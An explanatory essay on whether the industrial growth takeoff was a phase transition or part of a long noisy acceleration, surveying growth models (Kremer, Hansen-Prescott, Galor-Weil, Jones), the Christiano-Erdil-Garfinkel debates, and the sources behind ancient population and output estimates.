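# Was the industrial growth takeoff a phase transition or part of a noisy acceleration? What the historical data can support

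## The two accounts and the terms they use

The industrial growth takeoff is the large and lasting rise in the growth rate of world output that came with the Industrial Revolution, the shift to machine production that began in Britain in the eighteenth century. Researchers agree that growth sped up but disagree about what kind of event this was. On the phase transition view, the world economy passed from a slow growth regime into a fast one. On the noisy acceleration view, growth had been tending to accelerate for thousands of years, with long lucky and unlucky stretches, and the Industrial Revolution was one of the lucky ones.

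The usual yardstick is gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy in a year, corrected for prices. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* starts in the year 1. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, put together a longer series and worked mainly with the part from 10,000 BCE onwards. In dollars of 1990 it runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE through $274 billion in 1500 to $73.6 trillion in 2019. Growth rates this small are easier to grasp as doubling times, the years output takes to double at a given rate, which is about 70 divided by the percentage rate. Roodman's figures imply these:

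| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.04% | 1,800 years |
| 1 to 1000 | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.17% | 420 years |
| 1500 to 1700 | 0.19% | 370 years |
| 1700 to 1820 | 0.5% | 130 years |
| 1820 to 1870 | 0.8% | 80 years |
| 1870 to 1913 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913 to 1950 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950 to 2019 | 3.9% | 18 years |

The early rows depend heavily on guesses about population, and other series give different numbers. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Paul Christiano used estimates by the economist Brad DeLong to count successive doublings since the year 1, which took roughly 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years. The order of magnitude is the same, with doublings that once took a millennium or more and now take about two decades.

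The two sides often argue about different series, total output and output per person. On Roodman's figures, population grew sixfold between the year 1 and 1820, while output per person rose by only half, from $467 to $712. This roughly fits a Malthusian economy, in which extra people absorb extra output, so income per person stays near a fixed level. After 1820, output per person became the larger part of growth, so its long-run graph is a nearly flat line with a sharp bend. After the bend, the line can be very steady in a frontier economy, meaning a country at the highest productivity of its time, which cannot grow by copying richer ones. Roodman puts growth per person in the United States at an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. The series for output per person therefore appears to have two regimes, while the table above shows growth rates that climb, with pauses, over many centuries.

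### Growth that depends on size

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. Superexponential growth, which many writers call hyperbolic, is growth whose percentage rate rises with the size of the economy. One formula covers both cases:

growth rate = s × (output)^B

Here s is a constant and the exponent B is the scale effect. Suppose an economy is growing at 0.1% a year, a doubling time of 700 years, and its output then grows fourfold. Its new growth rate depends only on B.

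| Scale effect B | Growth rate after output has grown fourfold | New doubling time | Years the fourfold growth took | Years from the start until the curve reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 700 years | 1,400 | never |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 350 years | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 175 years | 750 | 1,000 |

The last column follows directly from the formula. With B = 1 every doubling takes half as long as the one before, and with B = 0.5 about 70% as long, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite span, equal to 1 divided by (B × the starting growth rate). Defenders of the superexponential view read the curve as a forecast that growth will keep accelerating until some physical or social limit intervenes, not as a prediction of infinite output.

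Writers disagree about how large B must be for growth to count as hyperbolic. Some reserve the term for B = 1, where the growth rate is proportional to output. Roodman has complained that this confuses the argument, since any B above zero gives an accelerating curve that reaches infinity in finite time. What matters here is whether B is positive.

Real economies also experience shocks, such as plagues, wars, good harvests and runs of useful inventions. Roodman represents this informally by adding two terms to the growth rate, a constant for steady decay or gain and a random disturbance at every moment. In a superexponential economy, a shock changes the later growth rate as well as the level of output. If a plague destroys a quarter of output when B = 1, growth in the example drops from 0.1% to 0.075% a year, and the date when output becomes infinite moves from 1,000 years away to about 1,330.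 With B = 0, growth would continue at 0.1% from the lower level.

Autocorrelation is the tendency of a shock in one period to resemble the shock in the period before. If growth in one century is 0.2 percentage points above a model's prediction, the best guess for the next century's shock is zero with an autocorrelation of 0, 0.06 points with 0.3, and 0.18 points with 0.9. In the last case, unexpectedly high growth usually persists for several centuries. This matters for the dispute because a noisy process with very strong autocorrelation produces long periods of fairly steady growth at different rates, and it is then hard to say how it differs from a sequence of regimes.

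### The accounts as their holders put them

In the phase-transition account, growth moved between a few regimes, each with its own typical rate, through comparatively short transitions. In statistical terms, the record contains structural breaks, which are dates when a model's parameters change. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) gives the best-known numerical version, with three "growth modes" (regimes of exponential growth, each with its own doubling time) for hunting, farming and industry.

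The forecaster Ege Erdil holds a looser version, in which each transition takes less time than a single doubling in the regime it ends. When pressed to make this precise, Erdil sketched a model with five free parameters. One sets the typical number of doublings in a regime, two describe how much faster each regime is than the last, one sets the scatter from year to year, and one sets the smoothness of the transitions. The researcher Ben Garfinkel leans the same way but is vaguer about the mechanism. His *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) describes the Industrial Revolution as a fairly brief change in which some barrier to growth fell, the economy reached a tipping point, or a new feedback loop started.

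The noisy-acceleration account holds that one process with a rising average growth rate, large shocks and mild autocorrelation produced the whole record. Garfinkel calls this "stable dynamics", meaning that growth rates did jump at around the time of the Industrial Revolution, but had been rising irregularly since the start of farming. Christiano, an AI safety researcher and the account's most persistent defender in these debates, thinks that acceleration arrives more or less at random, on a timescale set by the current growth rate, so each doubling of output carries a fair chance of a further speed-up. On this view "we can draw boundaries around periods of high-growth and call those revolutions", but we choose where the boundaries go. The noise represents factors that vary by chance, such as how well institutions are working and how easy the technologies within reach are.

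The two sides disagree mostly about the transition from farming to industry, and are closer on the start of farming. Christiano accepts that there is at least an argument in principle for a real break when farming began, because people can increase the food they grow in a way they can't increase the food they find, and growth changes character once grown food outweighs found food. Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, suggests that perfect information might show smooth acceleration in some periods and distinct modes in others.

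### The exchanges of 2020 and 2022

In a 2020 essay, Garfinkel examined whether the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the world economy from the first farmers up to the twentieth century. Garfinkel concluded that the figures for early periods were far too poor to show this, and that a one-off transition fitted at least as well. Christiano agreed about much of the data but disagreed about what to conclude when data are poor. If the numbers are uninformative, the choice depends on prior expectations, and Christiano thought a single noisy process was a better starting point than three separate exponentials, which need extra parameters. Roodman mostly sided with Christiano, but allowed that the accelerations "may be best seen as episodic". In the end, Garfinkel considered the two accounts at least comparably plausible, and gave weight to the fact that most prominent economic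 historians describe a break.

The argument resumed in March 2022 in the comments on an essay by Erdil, which used the past transitions to estimate how soon another might come and named artificial general intelligence as its most likely cause. A reader objected that the shift from farming to industry looked compatible with continuous acceleration. Erdil found this baffling and asked how hyperbolic growth could explain two centuries of nearly constant growth in output per person in the United States and Britain.

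Christiano answered that the constancy was overstated. The figures Christiano cited put British output per person at about £2,300 in 1800, £4,900 in 1900 and £24,400 in 2000, so it grew more than twice as fast in the second century as in the first. Christiano admitted that a hyperbolic model would have predicted growth closer to four times as fast, and that the slowdown since 1960 fit the model even less well. Erdil replied that the errors in Roodman's own model follow exactly the pattern a phase transition would produce, with forecasts that are too low after 1820 and too high in recent decades.

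Christiano granted that successive errors tend to be similar, but did not think the hypothesis of "a few phase transitions" was really supported over "it's pretty noisy with mild autocorrelation". This was partly because Hanson's kind of model has eight parameters, enough to fit most runs of similar errors whether or not regimes exist. Christiano also guessed that if both models were fitted to history every hundred years and used to forecast the next century, the noisy one would earn the better log score, the logarithm of the probability a model gave to what then happened. Erdil thought this could well be true, but doubted that a good average score was the right test for a question about rare, sudden jumps. Later in the thread, after looking at output figures for Britain, Erdil conceded that the picture was less clear than it had seemed.

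### What the physics metaphor commits one to

In physics, a phase transition such as freezing or boiling occurs when a small change in conditions makes a substance behave quite differently. Physicists track it with an order parameter, a quantity whose value marks which phase the substance is in. Erdil gave the example of aluminium gas cooled from 3,000 kelvin to a tenth of a kelvin, which condenses, then freezes, and finally becomes superconducting. The first two changes show up in density and the third in electrical conductivity. Successive economic transitions might likewise alter different things.

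Calling a change in growth a phase transition implies that the economy works differently before and after it, and that the transition is short compared with the regimes on either side. It does not require a single cause, a sudden jump in output, clean exponential growth within each regime, or a law that determines when the next transition comes. One critic in the 2022 thread suspected that using the term meant assuming such a law from only two examples. Erdil agreed that the essay's world figures could not justify the term by themselves, and based it on more detailed evidence that falling birth rates, urbanisation and new political forms arrived together with industry.

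Both sides use the phase transition metaphor. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who hold that the infinity in a superexponential curve should be read as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, like a phase transition. In their usage, the transition comes after the smooth acceleration and ends it.

### What each account predicts

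In principle, the two accounts differ most in what they predict for the period before 1500. If one process ran throughout, average growth rates should drift upwards across the farming millennia. If farming was a regime, they should show no such drift, only surges and relapses around a typical rate or, as Garfinkel guesses, irregular growth below a low ceiling. Output per person is little help in telling the accounts apart, since it should stay nearly flat either way. Garfinkel thinks the idea that growth was always accelerating must be tested almost entirely on the early data, because any series with one large, lasting rise in its growth rate will yield a positive B, whatever came before the rise. But the predicted difference is small in the period where the data are least bad. In Roodman's series, output grows 3.5-fold between the year 1 and 1500. With a scale effect of 0.5, growth should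 then be 1.9 times as fast at the end as at the start, say 0.08% a year instead of 0.04%. A plague or a poor estimate of the Roman world's population can obscure a difference that small.

For the years from 1500 to 1800, the phase-transition account predicts that growth will leave its old range and climb towards a new one within a few centuries, starting in one place and spreading to the rest of the world by imitation. Erdil dated the British transition from the first half of the seventeenth century to about the end of the Napoleonic Wars. Because other regions followed at different times, the world average should rise gradually rather than suddenly, which makes the prediction harder to refute than it sounds. The noisy-acceleration account also predicts rising growth in these centuries, but as a continuation of earlier acceleration. Several advanced regions should already be growing unusually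 fast by earlier standards, and the exact place and date of the takeoff should be largely a matter of chance. Christiano roughly estimated that someone forecasting from the year 1000 with Roodman's model would have been uncertain about the date by 500 to 1,000 years.

The two accounts' predictions differ again for the period since 1800, and here the data are good enough to challenge both. The phase-transition account predicts that once the transition is over, growth will fluctuate around a new typical rate for many doublings. The noisy-acceleration account predicts that the rate will keep climbing. World output grew about 14-fold between 1950 and 2019, so a scale effect of 0.5 implies that growth should have been nearly four times as fast at the end of that period as at the beginning. It was not, since the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, hardly shorter than the 20 years Christiano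 gives for the one that ended in 1960. A defender of noisy acceleration has to attribute this to a long run of bad luck, which requires more than a little autocorrelation, or to something the simple formula omits, most obviously the fall in birth rates. The century and a half before 1950 is harder to reconcile with the phase-transition account. The growth rate of world output quadrupled between 1700–1820 and 1870–1913 and rose again after 1950, and a defender of that account has to explain such a long climb by the slow spread of industry from country to country.

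## Growth theories that produce a break and theories that produce steady acceleration

To explain why growth would speed up with size, as the formula assumes, growth economists usually point to the nonrivalry of ideas, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. A better plough costs the same to invent whether a thousand farmers copy it or a million do. A larger population should have more inventors, and each invention should do more good. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) combines this idea with Malthus's account of population, and its model is the usual theoretical support for the noisy-acceleration account.

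### Kremer's model step by step

Kremer starts with production:

output = A × p^α

Here A is the level of technology, p is population and α is a number between 0 and 1. The quantity of land is fixed, so it can be set to one. Because α is below 1, each additional person on the same land adds less output than the last. Output per person is A ÷ p^(1−α), where 1−α is land's share of output. Kremer calls a third a generous estimate of that share, since landlords in sharecropping contracts usually took less than half the crop. At a third, an eightfold rise in population with unchanged technology would halve income per person.

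In the Malthusian part of the model, population grows when income per person is above a fixed level and shrinks when it is below, so technology determines how many people the land can support. That number is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), which is A cubed if land's share is a third. If technology improves by 10%, population ends up 33% larger and income per person returns to its original level.

Then the inventors. Each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others are alive, so

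growth rate of technology = g × p

where g measures how inventive the average person is. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, and therefore

growth rate of population = (g ÷ (1−α)) × p

In this model, the growth rate of population is proportional to population. Income per person is constant, so total output grows at the same rate as population and follows the superexponential formula with a scale effect B of exactly 1. Kremer's regressions on world population and comparison of long-isolated regions both favour the model, at least for the period before birth rates fell in recent decades.

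Kremer's model can produce something that looks very like an industrial revolution, even though no date in it is special. In the simple version, population catches up with technology instantly. In a fuller version, Kremer limits how fast population can grow and assumes that birth rates fall once people are rich enough. Technology grows faster as population rises. For a long time the lag in population hardly matters, but eventually technology outruns population, income climbs, couples have fewer children, and income climbs faster still. A graph of output per person would be nearly flat and then bend sharply upwards, although the same equations apply throughout. This weakens any argument for a phase transition that rests on the bend alone.

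The fuller version can also produce steady growth in income per person after the bend if population keeps growing at a steady rate and each advance makes the next somewhat harder. But Roodman points out that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person stayed roughly constant.

### If ideas get harder to find

The assumption about inventors is the one most open to attack, because modern research seems to need more and more effort to keep technology growing at the same rate. Following the economist Charles Jones, Kremer rewrites it as

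yearly addition to technology = g × p^ψ × A^φ

The exponent ψ (psi) is below 1 if inventors duplicate one another's work and above 1 if they help one another. The exponent φ (phi) describes what past inventions do to the next one. At φ = 1 the original assumption returns. Below 1, a constant number of inventors produces a falling growth rate, and below 0 even the absolute size of each year's advance shrinks. Dividing by A, and using the Malthusian link between technology and population to replace A with p^(1−α), gives

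B = ψ − (1−φ) × (1−α)

Growth accelerates as long as B is positive. With ψ = 1 and a land share of a third, a 1% improvement in technology raises population, and therefore the number of inventors, by 3%. The effort needed to keep technology growing at the same rate rises by (1−φ)%. If that is less than 3%, growth speeds up.

| φ | B if land's share is one third | B if land's share is one tenth |
|---|---|---|
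| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| −2.1 | −0.03 | 0.69 |
| −3 | −0.33 | 0.6 |
| −9 | −2.33 | 0 |

Roodman derived the values −2.1 and −3 from data on American research between 1930 and 2015 in work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Which value applies depends on how one measures research effort. At −2.1, a doubling of technology cuts the growth rate that a given research effort yields to about a ninth. With a land share of a tenth, which Kremer tries out for an economy that also uses capital, growth would easily keep accelerating despite this drop. With a land share of a third, it would fall short of accelerating, narrowly at −2.1 and clearly at −3, and would slow as the world's population grew.

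Acceleration can continue even if ideas get much harder to find, but only if fixed land matters little, and a land share of a tenth looks low for a world of farmers. Nobody has measured φ for the Middle Ages, though, and the twentieth century may be a poor guide to it. Kremer assumed that B was 1 through most of history and that modern technology grows at 2% a year while population grows at 1%, which implies φ = 0.4 and ψ = 1.2. That φ is far above −2.1, but its derivation assumes the historical scale effect that is in dispute.

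Population growth would also be proportional to population if technological progress depended only on the existing level of technology, not on population (ψ = 0 and φ = 4). Kremer rejects this version because technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, and under φ = 4 its growth rate would then have risen eightfold.

### A second way of producing things

The simplest theories with a break have two technologies, one of which goes unused for a long time. In *Malthus to Solow*, Hansen and Prescott (1998; journal version 2002) describe an economy that can make the same good on family farms, which need land, or in factories, which need only labour and capital. Productivity improves by itself in both, by about 0.09% a year on farms and 1.2% in factories. At first a factory would lose money at the going wage, so nobody opens one. As long as everyone farms, population growth keeps wages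 and the return on capital flat, so the productivity a factory needs to break even stays the same while factory productivity keeps rising. Once factories can break even, labour and capital move into them, where land no longer holds back output, and income per person starts to rise.

Hansen and Prescott stress that the switch is inevitable and needs no outside shock or parameter change. They set the model to match English growth before 1800 and rich-country growth after 1945, with periods of 35 years. Within three periods, or 105 years, farms employ less than 1% of the economy's labour and capital. Output had been growing at about 0.3% a year, which doubles it roughly every 230 years, so the changeover takes less than half a doubling time and easily passes Erdil's one-doubling test for a phase transition.

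However, the argument depends on the odd assumption that factory productivity grows by 1.2% a year for centuries before there are any factories. Hansen and Prescott also choose the productivity growth rates of both methods to match the record, so their model explains how an economy could move from one steady rate to another, but not why there should be two steady rates.

Such a switch may not look like a switch in total output. Suppose a new sector grows at 2% a year and starts as 1% of an economy, while the rest grows at 0.1%. The two sectors do not interact, and no workers move between them. Total output then grows at the average of the two rates, weighted by each sector's current share of output.

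| Year | Total output | New sector's share | Growth of the total per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 0.12% | 590 years |
| 50 | 107 | 3% | 0.15% | 470 years |
| 100 | 117 | 6% | 0.22% | 320 years |
| 150 | 135 | 14% | 0.38% | 190 years |
| 200 | 173 | 30% | 0.68% | 100 years |
| 250 | 268 | 53% | 1.10% | 64 years |
| 300 | 514 | 74% | 1.51% | 46 years |
| 350 | 1,164 | 88% | 1.77% | 40 years |
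| 400 | 2,902 | 95% | 1.90% | 37 years |
| 450 | 7,570 | 98% | 1.96% | 36 years |
| 500 | 20,120 | 99% | 1.98% | 35 years |

The growth rate rises in every row, with no visible date at which a new regime began. Fitting the superexponential formula to the start and end of the first 250 years gives a B of about 2.3, a strong scale effect, although neither sector's growth depends on size. Fitting it to the next 250 years gives about 0.14. The difference from a superexponential economy appears in the data from before year 0, when the new sector was too small to matter and the total grew at a constant 0.1%, however far back one looks. In a superexponential economy, growth would have been rising slowly in those centuries too.

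Growth also rises more slowly in this example than in Hansen and Prescott's model. It takes 350 years to go from 0.15% to 1.9%, because the new sector starts tiny and can expand only through its own growth. In their model, workers and capital can move out of farming, and the transition takes about a century. So how abrupt the break looks in total output depends heavily on how easily resources can move between sectors.

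### An equilibrium that disappears

The two-technology model takes productivity growth as given. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil 1997) ties it to parents' decisions about their children. The paper, published as an article in 2000, is the best-known version of unified growth theory, which tries to describe stagnation and modern growth with one set of equations.

Parents in this model have limited time and must divide it between having more children and educating the ones they have. Education pays when technology is changing quickly, because a child can then no longer learn enough by watching its parents work. If technology changes more slowly than a certain threshold, parents choose no education at all. The speed of change depends in turn on how educated people are and on how many of them there are. What happens next depends on the size of the population:

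- When population is small, technology creeps along below the threshold and nobody goes to school. If a burst of education happened by accident, it would fade, so the economy always falls back to the same place.
- When population is of middling size, a second state becomes possible, in which educated people produce fast change and fast change makes education worthwhile. The economy stays in its old state anyway, since small disturbances still die out.
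- When population is large, technology passes the threshold even without any schooling. Parents begin to educate their children, technology speeds up further, and the old state no longer exists for the economy to fall back to.

Galor and Weil place a Post-Malthusian regime between the Malthusian regime and Modern Growth. In this middle stage, faster progress at first gives families the means to have more children, so population growth rises along with income. Modern Growth begins when the return on education gets high enough that parents have fewer children and invest more in each. They report that total output in Western Europe grew by 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1700 and by 0.6% from 1700 to 1820, with population growth accounting for two thirds of that growth in both periods. These figures fit a long middle stage better than a single jump.

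Galor (2025), in *Unified Growth Theory*, explains why this design is better than a cruder one in which the economy has two stable states and a large shock moves it from one to the other. Productivity gains in the eighteenth century were gradual, so there was no such shock. If the old state vanishes, the economy can leave it gradually and still never return. Galor compares this to a kettle on a steady flame, where heat builds up invisibly until the water boils, and explicitly calls the change a phase transition.

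In unified growth theory, the process that leads to the takeoff is more or less Kremer's feedback, in which population and technology speed each other up. This continues for 12,000 years, during which population grows 400-fold, and the rate of technical progress rises slowly throughout the Malthusian period. The theory therefore has both a long acceleration and a real change of regime at the end of it. Garfinkel put theories of this sort closer to the noisy-acceleration side, because in them the fast growth of the nineteenth century comes from dynamics that had been at work since early human history.

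There is also some doubt about what the slow variable is. Besides population size, Galor suggests people's inherited traits and habits. If families that invested more in each child left more descendants, the inclination to invest would spread, and this could set off the takeoff whatever the size of the population. Galor's evidence is a genealogy of nearly half a million descendants of European settlers in Quebec between 1608 and 1800, in which founders with moderate numbers of children had the most descendants after several generations. The result is striking, but it comes from one colony with plenty of empty land, and Galor takes a big step in extending it to the whole Malthusian era. If that step is right, the takeoff does not need a scale effect.

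### Jones's mixture of the two

In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999, published 2001), Jones keeps the feedback between people and ideas and adds a variable that can jump, the share of output that goes to inventors through patronage, prizes, patents or any other way of profiting from their work. In the model, this is also the share of workers who look for new ideas.

For income per person to take off, the gains from new ideas must outweigh the diminishing returns caused by fixed land. This condition is equivalent to Kremer's condition that B is above zero. If it fails, technology and population can grow forever without people becoming any richer. Jones picks values that satisfy it comfortably, including φ = 0.5.

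With inventors' share held at 0.5% of output, the simulated world nearly stagnates for thousands of years and then takes off at roughly the right time, but the simulation overstates world population. Jones therefore calculates the share needed in each period to reproduce the population estimates exactly, and adds temporary falls in productivity for periods when population shrank or barely grew, such as the centuries of the Mongol invasions and the Black Death. The share varies between zero and 0.9% before 1900, and Jones assumes 5% for the twentieth century.

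On these figures, humanity produced 110,000 times as many new ideas a year in the twentieth century as in the long period after 25,000 BCE. Jones attributes a factor of 108 to having more people, a factor of 4 to building on earlier ideas, and a factor of 245 to the larger share for inventors. In his model, if that share had stayed at its nineteenth-century level, the takeoff would still have come, but more than 300 years later. The model therefore makes an industrial revolution inevitable, but not at the time it happened.

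Those factors look more precise than they are. Nobody measured inventors' share of output in 3000 BCE; Jones chose the value that makes the model match the population series. He acknowledges that the exercise has roughly as many free parameters as data points, so the perfect fit to population is no evidence for the model. A better test is whether the model reproduces data it was not fitted to, and those results are mixed. Simulated income per person stays low for millennia and then rises sharply, as actual income did. But simulated population growth peaks in 2025 and growth in consumption per person around 2125, whereas both seem to have peaked in the 1960s.

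The more durable idea is that better protection for inventors does little when few people can respond to it and a great deal when many can. The same reform could therefore have done little in the year 1000 and transformed the world in 1800, so it would make little sense to ask whether the reform or the long build-up of population was the "real" cause. Jones suggests a different explanation for the spurts of progress in ancient Rome and medieval China that came to nothing. Institutions that rewarded inventors may have developed there and then disappeared, after which the limits of fixed land took hold again.

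### Many small improvements

Anton Howes, a historian of invention, describes growth as a series of many bounded improvements. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, has described earlier breakthroughs in similar terms. Water mills, the horse collar and the printing press each transformed an industry, but once people had adopted them, further progress slowed and sometimes stopped.

Suppose a typical improvement raises total output by 5% over a century and is then exhausted, adding about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth while it lasts. If improvements come one at a time, the whole economy grows at only that rate, and output in any one trade spurts and then levels off. If twenty are under way at once, growth is about 1% a year and fairly smooth, even though each improvement still runs out. This is consistent with both accounts. If the number of improvements under way rises with the number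 of people who might make them, total output accelerates irregularly, much as Christiano supposes. If the number under way jumps because people start to look for improvements in a new way, the growth regime changes.

Mokyr thinks there was a jump, which he has called a phase transition in which the old parameters no longer hold. In his account, practical know-how and scientific understanding began to reinforce each other, so that inventions after 1760 led to more inventions instead of petering out. Mokyr won half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for identifying the prerequisites of sustained growth through technological progress. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for their theory of growth through creative destruction, in which new products displace old ones. Kremer had cited their work as typical of theories in which a larger population brings faster technological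 change, so each side of the dispute can claim some support from the award.

### Whether a simple law can produce episodes

In the 2020 exchange, Roodman objected that there seemed to be no simple differential equation (a rule for how fast something changes given its present state) that would make growth come in episodes. The superexponential formula, by contrast, covers the entire record with two constants. Garfinkel replied that formal models with transitions are easy to build, and listed several kinds without endorsing any in particular. Besides the two-sector models, they include versions of the economic historian Robert Allen's theory that high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing in Britain. In other models, machinery and education make each other more valuable, or weak property rights hold growth down until something removes the obstacle.

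Garfinkel is right about the number of models. Roodman's own survey cites about a dozen that reproduce the Industrial Revolution, most of which include two ways of using resources. A single episode does not need a complicated equation either. In the example with the 2% and 0.1% sectors, total output follows a linear differential equation whose only constants are the two growth rates. The objection is stronger against a series of episodes, because each additional one requires another sector with its own growth rate. Erdil's five-parameter sketch generates successive regimes, but it is a statistical model that does not explain why people would behave that way.

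Roodman's deeper objection is that steady growth is itself hard to explain. In a model where output feeds back into every input, including technology, capital, population and education, constant growth is unstable under reasonable assumptions. Growth either takes off towards infinity or dies away. Economists get steady growth by assuming that at least one input grows at a rate fixed from outside, as Hansen and Prescott do with productivity. Roodman simulated a model with full feedback twice, changing the starting quantities of everything except population by about 0.3%. One economy stayed close to stagnation for a very long time and then exploded around 1800, a date Roodman chose by adjusting the starting point. The other sank into permanent poverty. So a single smooth process can produce a long flat stretch and then a sudden takeoff, and small differences at the start can greatly change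 the outcome.

This counts against the view that history is a series of naturally steady regimes. It is also a problem for Roodman, who accepts that no equally straightforward theory explains why growth per person in the leading countries has been nearly constant for 200 years. Those years are the best-measured part of the record, and a theory that rules out steady growth has trouble explaining them.

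### What theory can settle

Theory settles a few points about what counts as evidence. A single unchanging process can produce a sharp bend in output per person, as it does in Kremer's fuller model. Growth in total output can rise gradually even if there was a change of regime, because two sectors that each grow at a constant rate produce that pattern. A real break also doesn't require a dramatic event in Britain around 1760, since in Galor and Weil's model slow population growth alone makes the old equilibrium disappear.

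The theories, like the two accounts, disagree most about the farming millennia. In Hansen and Prescott's model, growth is flat until factories open. In Kremer's simple model, growth rises in proportion to population, so it should have become two and a half times as fast between the year 1 and 1500, when population rose from 170 million to 425 million on the estimates in his paper. In Galor and Weil's model, technical progress also speeds up before the takeoff, but they don't specify by how much. A clear upward drift in the early figures would contradict Hansen and Prescott's pure two-regime model, but it would be consistent with Galor and Weil's unified growth theory, including its phase transition.

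We can't tell from economic reasoning alone which of these to expect, because B can be anywhere from slightly below zero to 1 with defensible values for land's share and for the difficulty of finding ideas. Only estimates of population and output for the centuries before 1500 can narrow that range.

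## Where the figures for ancient and medieval output come from

World output is population multiplied by output per person, and nobody recorded either for the whole world until modern times. The long series are reconstructions that draw on a handful of works. The population figures before 10,000 BCE come from a 1960 magazine article by the ecologist Edward Deevey. Nearly all the later ones, up to 1900, come from *Atlas of World Population History* (McEvedy and Jones, 1978). The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated output per person for the years 1, 1000, 1500 and a series of later dates. Brad De Long and then Roodman extended these estimates back to the start of farming and earlier.

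### Population before the year 1

Deevey multiplied the area where people lived by the number of people each square kilometre could support. For 300,000 BCE, according to Roodman, Deevey used 85 million square kilometres and 0.012 people per square kilometre, which gives one million people. Nobody can observe either number, and Deevey later called this work "not very professional". Birchenall (2007) objects in *Population and Technology* that Deevey assumed both the area and the density kept rising, which builds acceleration into the series. Recent hunter-gatherers live at lower densities in temperate regions than in tropical ones, so spreading into colder land may well have lowered the average density.

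McEvedy and Jones reached their figure for 10,000 BCE in a similar way. Gorillas live at about one per square kilometre. Early humans ate more meat, and meat-eaters need more land, so McEvedy and Jones put human density at a tenth of that. They took *Homo erectus* to have ranged over 68 million square kilometres, a quarter of it habitable, which gives 1.7 million individuals. Later humans roughly doubled this territory by settling the far north, Australia and the Americas, and the climate improved, so they put the total at about 4 million. The density has some support, since it matches that of Aboriginal Australians in modern times, but the estimated growth up to 10,000 BCE comes almost entirely from adding land.

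For the next 9,600 years, the evidence gets thinner. The atlas is mainly a set of graphs for individual countries, and these graphs start in 400 BCE. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel reported that Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from "a single speculative paragraph". The likely paragraph is in the atlas's closing overview of the world. McEvedy and Jones write there that population grew sluggishly until 5000 BCE, gained nearly 50% in the following millennium and about 100% in each of the next three, and then doubled in 500 years to reach 100 million. Kremer's table has the same story in numbers:

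| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year until the next date |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045% |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 0.034% |
| 4000 BCE | 7 | 0.069% |
| 3000 BCE | 14 | 0.066% |
| 2000 BCE | 27 | 0.062% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.139% |
| 500 BCE | 100 | 0.135% |

The growth rates are "about 100% per millennium" rounded and converted to annual rates, although they look like measurements. Garfinkel's description is slightly harsh, because the atlas also has a few early figures for Europe, such as 5 million people in 2000 BCE and 10 million in 1000 BCE. But these are the same kind of estimate, and Europe had only about a fifth of the world's people.

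The series also switches sources at 10,000 BCE, from Deevey to McEvedy and Jones. Kremer's table has 3.34 million people in 25,000 BCE and 4 million in 10,000 BCE, which implies growth of 0.0012% a year. To avoid mixing sources, Kremer calculated growth for this period from Deevey's figures alone and got 0.0031%. The choice is sensible, but it more than doubles the estimated growth rate of the last hunter-gatherers.

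### Why the estimates agree

Roodman found that published world population series rarely differ by more than 30% where they overlap. He attributed this to copying, with each writer adjusting earlier figures or extending them further back. De Long used Kremer's population series because any other would have given much the same result, but he added that this agreement did not make the estimates correct.

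Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, traced the copying in detail. McEvedy and Jones relied heavily on work from decades earlier, especially a 1948 study by the historian Josiah Russell. Maddison used their atlas to fill gaps and for all dates before 1500. The demographer Jean-Noël Biraben, whose figures are more independent, admitted that he had collected published numbers for each country, drawn a curve through them and extended it into the past. The demographer John Durand graded an earlier set of estimates by Colin Clark from A to D. Most got a D, meaning Clark had assumed a growth rate without specific evidence for the place and time. No figures for dates before 1750 got better than a C, except those for China.

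The growth models also use the same numbers. Jones took them from Kremer, changing the year 1 to the year 0 so that the model could run in 25-year steps. Hanson (2000) took De Long's output series, which contains them, and changed only the population before 10,000 BCE. Roodman used the atlas directly. Researchers on both sides of the dispute have therefore fitted their models to much the same ancient figures, so the fits of several models are not independent pieces of evidence.

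### Income per person

Maddison's early income figures are mostly judgements about how fast incomes could have grown. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, reports that in the 1990s Maddison favoured assuming that between 1500 and 1820 incomes stayed constant in Asia and Africa and grew by 0.1% a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe and 0.2% a year in Western Europe. Extending this approach further back meant assuming that everyone lived near subsistence before 1500. Maddison later published world average incomes of $467 for the year 1, $453 for 1000 and $566 for 1500, in 1990 dollars.

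Economists at the University of Groningen have kept revising this work as the Maddison Project. The 2023 release, which Our World in Data uses, covers 169 countries. Newberry found that its regional figures leave gaps when added together, so it does not solve the problem of a world total for ancient times. Roodman kept Maddison's own 2010 world totals and added the project's newer estimates only for Western Europe.

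To estimate income further back, De Long assumed a Malthusian economy, where faster population growth is a sign of higher income. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more world income per person. De Long applied this relationship to Kremer's population figures for every earlier date. It gives an estimated income of about $340 per person when the population isn't growing, and growth of 0.1% a year adds roughly $117.

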